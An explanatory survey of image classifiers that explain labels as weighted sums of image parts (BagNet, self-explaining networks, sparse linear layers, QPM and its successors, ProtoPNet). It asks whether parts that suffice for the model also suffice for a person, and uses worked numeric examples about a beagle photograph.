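# Explaining image classifiers by weighted sums of parts, and whether the parts are enough for a person

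## Part-based explanations and two meanings of "sufficient"

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "castle". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which contain millions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture got its label, so researchers often explain the label by highlighting the regions of the picture it depended on. Some classifiers make this easier because they compute each label's score as a weighted sum over a few parts of the image. The parts and their weights serve as the explanation.

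A classifier might label a photograph of a beagle on a lawn "beagle", and an explanation might highlight the head, a piece of the flank and a strip of grass as the reason. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example of this kind, a beagle photograph with the regions that fifteen methods selected, each region covering a fifth of the image.

The three regions may be sufficient for the classifier, which would still return "beagle" if it received nothing else. They may also be sufficient for a person, who could name the dog from those regions alone. Being sufficient in one sense does not guarantee being sufficient in the other.

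### How a classifier arrives at "beagle"

A trained network, called the backbone, turns the pixels into features, which are numbers that each measure how strongly a pattern (such as an edge, a fur texture or a drooping ear) is present. The classifier uses these features to compute a raw score, or logit, for every class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. To report a confidence, it converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

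A classifier that works by parts builds each logit by addition. A part is a region of the image, or a feature detected in it, that enters the sum as one term. Many systems cut the image into small square patches, and a part that consists of several patches, which need not touch, is a group. If part *i* has the score *y*ᵢ on its own and the weight *c*ᵢ, then

logit = *c*₁*y*₁ + *c*₂*y*₂ + … + *c*ₘ*y*ₘ

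and the product *c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ is the part's contribution. With invented numbers, and the same weights for both classes to keep the arithmetic short, the beagle photograph might come out like this:

| Part | Weight | Score for beagle | Contribution to beagle | Score for basset | Contribution to basset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Flank | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 |
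| Logit | | | 7.1 | | 5.9 |

The beagle logit is 1.2 higher than the basset logit, which would give beagle a probability of about 77% if these were the only two classes. The grass adds 0.8 to both logits, so it doesn't help decide between the breeds, but an explanation that showed only the beagle column would still list it among the reasons. The flank adds more to the basset logit than to the beagle logit.

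### Heatmaps and built-in explanations

The most-studied form of visual explanation is the heatmap, which colours each region of an image by its importance for a class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) builds one without looking inside the network. It covers random portions of the image many times and records the class score each time. Each pixel's importance is the average score across the trials in which it stayed visible.

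*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, calls an explanation post-hoc if a separate procedure produces it after the classifier has been trained. In a model that is interpretable by design, the explanation is a step of the computation itself. A classifier that computes its output as a weighted sum of parts is of this second kind. You et al. call a model a self-attributing network if its output is always a weighted sum of terms, each computed from a known subset of the input.

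The distinction matters because an explanation can be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model computed. A self-attributing network's explanation is faithful by construction, since the contributions it lists are the numbers that add up to the logit. This guarantee covers only the choice of parts and the addition, so the explanation doesn't show why the backbone gave the head a score of 9.

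A post-hoc explanation has no such guarantee, so researchers have to test it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. It treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

### Sufficient, necessary, convincing

A set of parts is sufficient for the model if the classifier still assigns the same label when everything else is hidden. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) formalize this. Let *f* be the model's score for the class, *τ* the threshold at which it assigns the label, and *x*ₛ the image with only the features in *S* visible. The set *S* is sufficient if *f*(*x*ₛ) ≥ *τ*, and they look for sufficient sets that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Their search starts from the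 whole input and repeatedly hides the feature whose removal lowers the score least. It then restores features, starting with the most recently hidden, until the score reaches the threshold again.

The threshold determines how demanding the test is. The basic definition in Kelly and Chockler's *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) requires only that the winning class stay the same. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a full photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a small set of its pixels keeps that label with a confidence of 0.04. Across three classifiers and three datasets, their method needed about 4% of the image on average. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) is stricter, requiring the visible patches to restore at least 90% of the classifier's confidence on the full image.

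A part is necessary if hiding it, while leaving the rest of the picture in place, changes the label. In the table above, the head is both sufficient and necessary, provided the weights of the remaining parts stay the same when others are hidden. The head alone scores 4.5 for beagle and 3.0 for basset, while the picture without the head scores 2.6 for beagle and 2.9 for basset.

A part is often sufficient or necessary but not both. Carter and colleagues describe a model whose score is the maximum of several separate pattern detectors, so any one pattern is enough for a high score. If the head alone and the flank alone each produce a high "beagle" score, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the score is instead the minimum of the detectors, a high score requires every pattern, so each is necessary and none is sufficient.

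Real classifiers are often of the first kind. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search through 5,000 photographs, each cut into 49 patches, using the 90% standard. About 30% of the photographs had more than one minimal sufficient region, even though two regions could share at most one patch. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows one image with three. An explanation that gives only one sufficient set may therefore omit other evidence the model could have relied on equally well. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the general point that a sufficient set is not necessary if the rest of the input also contains important features.

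A sufficient set of pixels can stop being sufficient when more of the picture is restored. Kelly and Chockler show a set that a classifier labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the whole photograph. Restoring a few more of the photograph's pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changes the label to a kind of newt.

Parts are sufficient for a person if someone who sees only those parts can give the label. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may well label a picture of a car on a road "car" because of the road. If it does, and the road alone still produces that label, then the road is sufficient for the model, and an explanation that highlights it is faithful. But a person who sees only a stretch of asphalt will most likely answer "road".

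An explanation is convincing if it leads a viewer to believe the label, whether or not the label is right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Its example is a text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, that gives reasons for another model's decisions. Those reasons may read well but have no connection to how the model decided. A faithful explanation can also convince a viewer of a wrong label. If the classifier mistakes a beagle for a basset because of its ears, a faithful explanation highlights the ears, and a viewer may well accept "basset" because of them.

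### Masking, insertion and deletion

All the tests on the model require hiding part of an image, which is called masking. A classifier has no input for "nothing here", so researchers have to fill the hidden area with black, grey, a blurred version of the picture, or the average value of each pixel over the dataset. The choice of fill can affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. Carter and colleagues prefer the average value because filling with zeros shifted the predictions more in their trials.

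The type of network matters too. You et al. cite earlier work in which blacked-out patches hurt the performance of ResNets, a common family of image networks, more than that of vision transformers, a newer design that processes images patch by patch. A claim that some parts suffice for a model is therefore always relative to what fills the rest of the image.

Two widely used measures, the deletion and insertion tests, apply masking step by step, using an explanation that ranks the pixels by importance. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both in the form now common. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. If the explanation ranks the pixels that matter first, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9, falls to 0.1 when half the pixels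 are gone, and ends at zero, the area is 0.275 (with straight lines between the points). If it is still 0.8 at the halfway point, the area is 0.625. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

Deletion therefore measures something like necessity, and insertion something like sufficiency, each as a matter of degree. Researchers disagree about which measure is more trustworthy. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it begins with the real image and stays close to it for the first steps, while insertion begins with an arbitrary blank image. You et al. object that deletion rewards models that use few features, regardless of how faithful the explanation is. Neither measure involves a human viewer, so an explanation could score well on both even if nobody could recognise a beagle in the pixels.

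Intersection-over-union relies on human judgement indirectly, because a person draws the outline of the object. The measure is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outlined object, divided by the total area they cover. If the beagle fills 30% of the photograph and a highlighted region of 20% lies wholly on the dog, the result is 20/30, or 0.67. If only half of the region lies on the dog, it is 10/40, or 0.25. A region much smaller than the object scores low even when it lies wholly on the object. If the dog fills 60% of the picture, a region of 20% can score at most 0.33.

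The measure shows whether the explanation highlights the object, but not whether the model used the object, so it would penalise the correct explanation for the classifier that relies on the road. A high value also does not mean that a person could name the object, since a region can lie entirely on a beagle and show only white fur.

### Two datasets and three questions for people

Most of the experiments on people use pictures from one of two collections. ImageNet is a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, mostly everyday objects and animals, such as "grocery store", "cassette player" and "beagle". A companion set, ImageNet-S, provides object outlines for 919 of these classes. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) contains 200 species of bird, many of which differ only in details of plumage or beak.

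Lay viewers already recognize many ImageNet classes. Anyone shown a photograph of a castle and the labels "castle" and "cassette player" can choose correctly without looking at the explanation, so the experiment would measure prior knowledge instead. Kim and colleagues therefore remove the class names from the predictions they show. On CUB, the names help little if the viewer is not a bird expert, so a correct choice has to come from comparing the images and explanations.

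The same ignorance rules out other experiments. If a person can't name the species from the whole photograph, their failure to name it from three fragments doesn't show that the fragments were too few. Even on ImageNet, it matters how specific the answer must be, because many people who see a beagle's head would answer "dog".

In a recognition test, people see only the highlighted parts and name the object. In a distinction test, they see explanations for several classes and choose the class they think is correct. In an agreement test, they see one prediction with its explanation and say whether they believe it. Success on one test does not imply success on another. For example, an explanation method that made every label look believable would do extremely well in agreement tests on correct predictions, but it would not help a viewer choose among four labels.

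## Class scores as sums over patches and sparse features

The beagle logit in the worked example was a sum of three invented contributions. Real classifiers of this kind differ mainly in what they add up. Some add one term for each small patch of the image, and others add one for each of a few features the backbone has learned. In both cases the list of terms is faithful by construction, but showing that a single term means anything to a reader is much harder.

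### The general form

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, set out a general form for such models. They start from linear regression, which predicts a number from measured quantities *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁*x*₁ + … + *θ*ₙ*x*ₙ + *θ*₀

They give three reasons why people can read this formula. The inputs are measurements with a known meaning. Each weight *θ*ᵢ shows how strongly and in which direction its input moves the result. Because the formula only adds up the weighted inputs, no input changes the effect of another.

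The formula does not suit images, where the inputs would be single pixels. A fixed weight for one pixel is of little use if the dog can stand anywhere in the picture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore replace the pixels with higher-level features and let the weights vary from image to image:

*f*(*x*) = *θ*₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*) + … + *θ*ₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)

Here *x* is the whole image, and *h*ᵢ(*x*) measures how strongly the *i*-th feature, called a concept, is present in it. The weight *θ*ᵢ(*x*) is the importance of that concept for the class in this image. The explanation of a prediction is the list of *k* pairs, each containing a concept's score and its weight. When there are several classes, each concept has one score and a separate weight for every class. The beagle table instead had one weight per part and a separate score for every class, but in both cases the contribution is the score multiplied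 by the weight.

A concept can be almost anything that yields a number, such as the sum of the pixels in a region, the output of an expert-designed filter, the distance between the image and a stored example, or a feature that a network learned.

If the weights can vary with the image, a weighted sum can equal the class score exactly without explaining it. Suppose a model has a single concept, and *h*₁(*x*) equals 1 for every image. Then *f*(*x*) is just *θ*₁(*x*), and the network that computes the weight does all the classifying. The explanation would always list the same concept, with a weight equal to the logit.

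Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola close the loophole by requiring the weights to be stable. Around every image *x*₀ there must be a neighbourhood and a constant *L* such that, for all images *x* in it,

‖*θ*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖

The weights may change only as fast as the concepts change, up to the factor *L*. In the model with one constant concept, the right-hand side is zero, so the weight cannot change within the neighbourhood and the trick fails. Since it is hard to impose this condition directly, they add a penalty to the training objective:

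‖∇*f*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)‖

The first term is how the score responds to small changes in the image. The second is how it would respond if the weights were constant, where *J* denotes the derivatives of the concepts. A coefficient on the penalty sets how much accuracy training gives up for stability.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also require the concepts to be interpretable and few in number, but they give no formula for either condition and leave both to the application. For learned concepts, they ask that the set preserve the relevant information in the image, that the concepts overlap little, and that each have an immediate meaning for a person. They work towards the first two during training by making a second network rebuild the image from the concepts and by encouraging most concepts to be absent from any one image. For the third, they display the training images in which a concept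 is strongest, a step they acknowledge is more subjective. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens, and another to stylised twos. These descriptions come from a person looking at the examples, and the model does not use them.

The general form also does not require a concept to come from a particular place in the picture, so a concept may depend on every pixel. You et al. define a self-attributing network more strictly, requiring each term to come from a known subset of the input.

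### BagNet: one term per patch

BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced, meets the stricter definition in a very simple way. Its model is the "bag of words", a way of classifying documents by counting which words occur and ignoring their order. Before deep learning, researchers classified images similarly, by counting typical local patterns. BagNet keeps this idea but learns the patterns with a modern network. It works in four steps:

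1. The network takes a square patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, depending on the version, and turns it into 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier turns those features into 1,000 logits, one for each ImageNet class.
3. The network does the same at positions all over the image, which gives a grid of logits for every class. Coloured in, the grid for "beagle" is the beagle heatmap.
4. The average of the grid is the image's logit for that class, and the usual conversion turns the logits into probabilities.

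In the general form, *h*ᵢ is the logit of the *i*-th patch and every weight is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of patches. If an image had four patches, with beagle logits of 12, 6, 2 and 0, its beagle logit would be 5, and the first patch would contribute 3 of that.

The network is a modified ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet repeatedly combines each position with its neighbours, so its final features draw on a large area. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the filters that do this with filters that handle one position at a time, so nothing outside a patch can affect its logits. Class activation maps, an earlier technique, also produce a heatmap from an average and a linear classifier, but they use an ordinary network. Brendel and Bethge object that the features at each position in such a network come from the whole image, so it is unclear which pixels a bright spot on the map stands for.

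Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five with the highest scores. By this measure, BagNet reached 80.5% on ImageNet with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about the level of AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to prominence in 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%. The images are 224 by 224 pixels, so the smaller patches each cover 0.6% of the picture and the larger ones 2.2%. The older pattern-counting methods had reached at most 75%. These figures date from 2019 and don't indicate what classifiers can do now. They show that a network can get most ImageNet labels roughly right from small patches, without information about how the patches fit together.

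People use the arrangement of an object's parts to recognize it. Brendel and Bethge point out that for BagNet, five separate wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because each wheel adds the same evidence with or without the frame and saddle. They also tested VGG-16, an ordinary network, on pictures that an algorithm had scrambled into textures, preserving local patterns but destroying overall shapes. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They report that the scrambling makes the task much harder for people, but they give no figure.

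BagNet's highest logits for flamingos come from patches showing beaks, and for bridegrooms from patches showing where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, they often come from patches showing fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Like the road in a photograph of a car, the fingers are good evidence for the model, but a person would be unlikely to guess the label from them.

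In other cases a viewer can see why the model made its mistake. The model labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" (a green apple) because of pieces of cucumber in the picture, whose edges look like apple skin when seen alone. In another photograph, patches of a thimble resemble a gas mask. Brendel and Bethge call the apple mistake comprehensible, but they knew both labels when they judged it. Kim and colleagues tested whether such heatmaps help other people choose between classes.

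Brendel and Bethge also set every patch logit above a threshold to one and every logit below it to zero. For some thresholds, the top-5 accuracy of the 33-pixel version stayed within three to four percentage points of its original value. The number of patches that support a class therefore matters much more than how strongly each one supports it, and fine differences in a heatmap's colour may reflect differences in strength that hardly affect the label.

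Patches that matter for BagNet's classifications tend to matter for those of ordinary networks too. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that a heatmap ranked highest, about 13% of the image, and recorded the probability an ordinary ResNet-50 still gave to its leading class. That probability was 0.26 with heatmaps from the 17-pixel BagNet, and 0.38 or higher with four standard methods that compute heatmaps from the ResNet-50 itself.

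### Shortening the final layer

A BagNet explanation has one term per patch. A sum over learned features can be much shorter, and most image classifiers already contain such a sum. The last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 multiplies each of 2,048 features by a weight for the class and adds the results, plus a constant. This sum is as exact as BagNet's, but 2,048 terms per class, or about two million for all of ImageNet, are too many for a person to read.

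Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the backbone as it was and replaced only this last layer. They fitted a new one in which most weights are exactly zero, using a standard statistical method, the elastic net. In its simplest version, for predicting a number *y* from features *X* over *N* examples, it chooses the weights *β* that minimize

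(1/2*N*) ‖*Xβ* + *β*₀ − *y*‖² + *λ* [ ½(1 − *α*) ‖*β*‖₂² + *α* ‖*β*‖₁ ]

The first part is the prediction error. The bracket is a penalty on the weights, and *λ* sets its strength. The penalty mixes the sum of the squared weights with the sum of their absolute values, in proportions that *α* controls. The absolute values make some weights exactly zero. Their penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so a feature gets no weight if using it would reduce the error more slowly than the penalty grows. The squared penalty barely grows near zero, so by itself it would shrink the weights without making them zero.

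Wong and colleagues solved the problem for a series of values of *λ*, producing layers that ranged from no features to all of them. They picked the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. Accuracy fell more on a small collection of ten kinds of scene, from 83.30% to 77.40%.

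Keeping the original layer and showing only its ten largest weights for each class would leave out much of what the layer relies on. Wong and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy on ImageNet with only those ten features, and then with all the others. The original layer's accuracy dropped from 74% to 58% with only the top ten, and it still reached 55% without them. The sparse layer reached 70% with its top ten features and only 11% without them. For the sparse layer, a short list therefore comes close to being both sufficient and necessary, at least on average over the dataset.

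### Can people predict the model from a few features?

Wong and colleagues also tested whether a shorter sum helps people. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they showed online workers five features that the model used for the class, without naming the class. Workers saw each feature's weight and a synthetic image that an algorithm had generated to activate the feature as strongly as possible. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the five synthetic images. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the class, whether or not it belonged to that class.

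The workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with features from the sparse layer and 35.6% of the time with features from the original layer. Guessing would give 33.3%. Workers who saw the sparse layer's features still chose the correct photograph 57.3% of the time when it belonged to a different class from the hidden one, so the result did not depend on recognising the object in the usual sense.

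The experiment shows that a short sum lets people predict the model from a sample of its terms. It does not show that sparse features are easier to understand, because the two groups also saw different shares of the sum. Both saw five features, but five is a far smaller share of the original layer's 2,048 than of the sparse layer's roughly 39 per class. For the type of network used in the test, the original layer classified only 29% of ImageNet correctly using its ten largest weights per class, against 61% using all of them. Workers shown the original layer's features may have understood all five and still failed to predict the model's answer, because those five did not determine it.

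Wong and colleagues also used a different network from the one with 72% accuracy. They chose a version trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs, because its synthetic images are easier for people to make out. Its sparse layer was 57.65% accurate. They note that the synthetic images from standard networks are often hard to make out, so the 63% may not carry over to the more accurate model.

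The task also differed from a recognition test, since the workers saw generated patterns instead of parts of a photograph and predicted the model's ranking instead of naming an object. Wong and colleagues showed five features in both conditions, so they did not test how well people would do with two or twenty.

### Classifiers with five features per class

Thomas Norrenbrock and colleagues at Leibniz University Hannover have reduced the number of terms to five. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) justify that number by citing George Miller's 1956 article, which put the capacity of human information processing at seven items, plus or minus two. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since Miller's article long predates explanations of image classifiers, and a person can hold five items in mind without understanding what they are.

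Tightening the elastic net to five features per class reduces ImageNet accuracy to 58.0%, because the backbone learned its features for a layer that could combine thousands of them. QPM (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model) changes the features as well, in three stages.

The first stage trains an ordinary network, with an extra term in the objective that pushes different features towards different places in the image. In the second stage, an optimization program selects 50 of the 2,048 features and assigns exactly five of them to each class. It maximizes

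Σ *a*(*c*,*d*) *w*(*c*,*d*) *s*(*d*) − Σ *r*(*d*,*d*′) *s*(*d*) *s*(*d*′) + Σ *b*(*d*) *s*(*d*)

where *s*(*d*) is 1 if the program keeps feature *d* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*(*c*,*d*) is 1 if it assigns that feature to class *c*. The number *a*(*c*,*d*) is the correlation, over the training images, between the strength of the feature and the presence of the class. The second sum is a penalty for keeping two features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features that concentrate on a small area. No two classes may have the same five features. The third stage trains the backbone further while the assignment stays fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them.

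The result is the simplest sum so far. Every weight is one or zero and stays the same for all images, so a class's logit is the total of its five feature values. With 50 features, five per class and 200 bird species, each feature is used for 20 species on average. Features are shared deliberately because a feature used for only one class could become a detector for that whole class, and the explanation of "beagle" would then only repeat the label. Norrenbrock and colleagues raise this objection to PIP-Net, a prototype-based classifier in which some features have up to 99% of their activation on a single class.

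*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension with two main changes. It forces many pairs of similar classes to share all but one of their features, and it sets negative feature values to zero, so a feature can raise a class's score but never lower it. The table gives accuracies in per cent, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. Q-SENN is a 2024 predecessor that allows negative as well as positive weights, and the Stanford Cars dataset covers 196 car models.

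| Classifier | Features per class | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Elastic net, backbone unchanged | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

With five terms, CHiQPM's accuracy is lower than the full sum's by 1.3 percentage points on CUB, 0.2 on Stanford Cars and 0.8 on ImageNet. Most of the gap between the second row and the others comes from retraining the features. Because of this retraining, a person who reads the explanation sees different features from the ones the original network found.

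The main evidence for interpretability in both papers comes from computed measures. One of these, structural grounding, draws on human judgement indirectly. Human annotators described each species in the CUB collection using 312 attributes, such as eye colour. Structural grounding takes the 25 pairs of species with the most similar descriptions and measures whether the classifier also represents them with similar features. The ordinary network scores 34.0, QPM 47.9 and CHiQPM 75.0. A high score means that species that look alike to people share features in the model, but it does not show that a viewer could say what any of those features is.

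### What the sum does not settle

In all these models, the contributions plus any constant add up to the logit, so the list includes everything that affects the score. This does not imply three further conclusions that can seem to follow from it.

Whether hiding a part removes exactly its contribution depends on the model. In BagNet it does for separate regions, as long as no patch touches both. If hiding one such region lowers the beagle logit by 0.8 and hiding another lowers it by 0.5, hiding both lowers it by 1.3. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's general form, hiding a part can also change the weights of the others. In QPM the weights are fixed, but hiding the dog's ear may change several of the five features at once, since each can draw on a large area of the image.

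Location is also a problem. Norrenbrock and colleagues draw a heatmap for each feature, which is useful for seeing where the feature is active. But the backbone is not restricted to small patches, so Brendel and Bethge's objection to class activation maps applies here too. The bright spot may lie on a dog's head while the feature's value depends partly on the area around the head.

The third is that a term has one meaning. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, found that QPM's features usually have several meanings. To make the problem visible, they trained QPM on a mixture of CUB and Stanford Cars. Many of the features served both birds and cars, although the two have hardly anything in common except colour. Such a feature is strong if the picture shows a certain pattern on a bird or a quite different pattern on a car. When it adds 3 to the logit of a gull, that contribution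 is exact, but the reader cannot tell from the feature alone what the model has detected.

This happens because classes share features, which also keeps features from becoming detectors for single classes. On ImageNet, with 50 features for 1,000 classes, an average feature serves 100 classes, and Norrenbrock and colleagues remark that no person could name one concept that is equally important to 100 classes. The network can serve that many classes efficiently with a feature that combines several simpler patterns. The step that makes the sum short enough to read therefore also makes its terms harder to name.

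MonoQPM splits each feature into its meanings after training. For each training image that activates a feature, the method records which units inside the network are switched on. It compresses each record to a single number and checks whether the numbers form one cluster or several. On the mixed dataset, it separated birds from cars perfectly without using information about which collection each image came from. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it found an average of 2.58 meanings per feature on CUB and 4.93 on ImageNet.

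These are meanings for the network, and Norrenbrock and colleagues deliberately avoid measuring them against human vocabulary, arguing that networks often use different concepts from people. A person might call both black and brown plumage "dark", while the network treats the two as unrelated. They test instead whether splitting the features improves prediction. They let the classifier return a set of labels large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, and measure the size of the set. A feature with several meanings inflates the set because it also supports classes that share only a meaning that doesn't apply to the image. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's. On CUB with a small vision transformer, one measure of set size improved and another got slightly worse.

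The smaller sets are good evidence that the split follows real distinctions inside the network, but they don't show whether a viewer could identify one of the separated meanings on seeing it.

### Support for one label over another

Even a term with a clear meaning can mislead if the explanation shows it for one class only. Statisticians have a measure for how far a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence *e* and the two hypotheses "beagle" and "basset", it is

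log [ *P*(*e* | beagle) / *P*(*e* | basset) ]

that is, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the dog is a beagle than if it is a basset. By Bayes' rule, adding this number to the logarithm of the odds before the evidence gives the logarithm of the odds after it. If several pieces of evidence are independent of each other within each breed, their weights of evidence add up.

A classifier that works by sums has the same structure. Because of how it converts logits into probabilities, the logarithm of the odds between two labels is the difference between their logits:

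log [ *p*(beagle) / *p*(basset) ] = logit(beagle) − logit(basset)

Each logit is a sum of contributions, so the difference between the "beagle" and "basset" logits is also a sum, with one term per part. Each term is the part's contribution to "beagle" minus its contribution to "basset". The table shows these terms for the three parts of the invented beagle example and adds a third class, "castle", also with invented numbers.

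| Part | Beagle | Basset | Castle | Beagle over basset | Beagle over castle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | +1.5 | +4.3 |
| Flank | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Grass | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 7.1 | 5.9 | 1.4 | +1.2 | +5.7 |

Whether the flank is evidence for "beagle" depends on the alternative class: it raises the odds of beagle against castle but lowers them against basset. The head multiplies the odds of beagle against basset by about 4.5 (e to the power 1.5), and the flank multiplies them by 0.74.

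The beagle column by itself has no fixed zero point, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the grass contributed ten more to each logit, giving 10.8 for beagle, 10.8 for basset and 10.9 for castle, an explanation that showed only the beagle column would make the grass look like by far the most important part of the picture.

The comparison with weight of evidence has limits. Patches of the same ear are not independent evidence, but BagNet counts each one in full. A patch's contribution therefore shows how much the model counts it, which may differ from how strong the evidence is. The split into one term per part is also exact only when "beagle" is compared with a single other label. The log odds of "beagle" against all other labels together include the logarithm of a sum over those labels, which does not divide exactly into one term per part.

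QPM's fixed weights make such comparisons easy to read. In one of Norrenbrock and colleagues' examples, the classes "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four of their five features. When the model chooses between the two, the shared features add the same amount to both logits and cancel out. The choice depends only on each class's remaining feature, and both of these features respond to the head. A list of the five reasons for "Rottweiler" would be faithful, but four of them would be equally good reasons for "Doberman". The comparison also predicts errors when the head is not visible, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph of such a Doberman that the model labels "Rottweiler".

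CHiQPM uses the features that classes share to return a set of classes when the evidence doesn't identify a single one. One example is a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, a black bird whose red eye distinguishes it from the similar Shiny Cowbird. In the photograph, the eye is pale and hard to see. The features for black birds are strong but the feature for the red eye is nearly zero, so the model returns a set of black bird species that includes the correct one. To build these sets, Norrenbrock and colleagues start from the most likely class and add others that share its strongest features.

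Wong and colleagues found that setting a single feature to zero corrected the label in more than 30% of the sparse layer's mistakes on ImageNet. They also showed online workers misclassified photographs with two synthetic images, one for the strongest feature of the wrong label and one for the strongest feature of the right label, without naming either. The workers found the wrong label's feature present in the photograph 70.7% of the time and chose it as the better match 60.1% of the time. When a random feature replaced it, they chose the random feature only 10.6% of the time.

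## Prototype parts and whether people see the same likeness

QPM's features have no names, so a reader has to look at examples of each one and guess what it detects. In a prototype network, each term of the sum pairs a region of the new photograph with a patch from a training photograph, and the reader should be able to see that the two look alike. A term such as "this region looks like that beagle's head" needs no name if people see the likeness, but experiments suggest that they often don't.

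### How ProtoPNet turns distance into a score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first popular network of this kind, in *This Looks Like That*. On the CUB birds it works in five steps:

1. The backbone turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each of the 49 positions has a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version.
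2. A prototype is a vector of the same length. There are ten for each species, or 2,000 in all. The network computes the squared distance *d*² between each prototype and each of the 49 feature vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.
3. It converts every squared distance into a similarity, log [(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)], where *ε* is a small positive constant.
4. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This is the prototype's score for the image, and the position it came from is the best-matching region.
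5. It multiplies the scores by the weights for a class and adds the results to get the logit.

The formula in the third step gives high values only to very close matches. When the distance is large, the fraction is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. When the distance is zero, the similarity reaches its maximum of log(1/*ε*), which would be infinite without *ε*. If *ε* is 0.0001, for example, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6, and the maximum is 9.2.

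Because of the fourth step, a second wheel raises a wheel prototype's score in ProtoPNet only if it matches the prototype better than the first, whereas in BagNet five wheels count five times.

The next table applies the steps to the beagle photograph, with invented distances and two prototypes for each breed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own breed and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Squared distance of best match | Similarity | Contribution to beagle | Contribution to basset |
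|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle head | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Beagle flank | 0.10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Basset head | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Basset flank | 0.08 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Logit | | | 7.0 | 5.6 |

If these were the only two classes, the model would give "beagle" a probability of about 80%. Both head prototypes probably match the same region of the photograph, so an explanation for either breed would pair the dog's head with another dog's head. Since both pairs look roughly alike, a viewer can follow the decision only by seeing that the head looks more like the beagle's than like the basset's.

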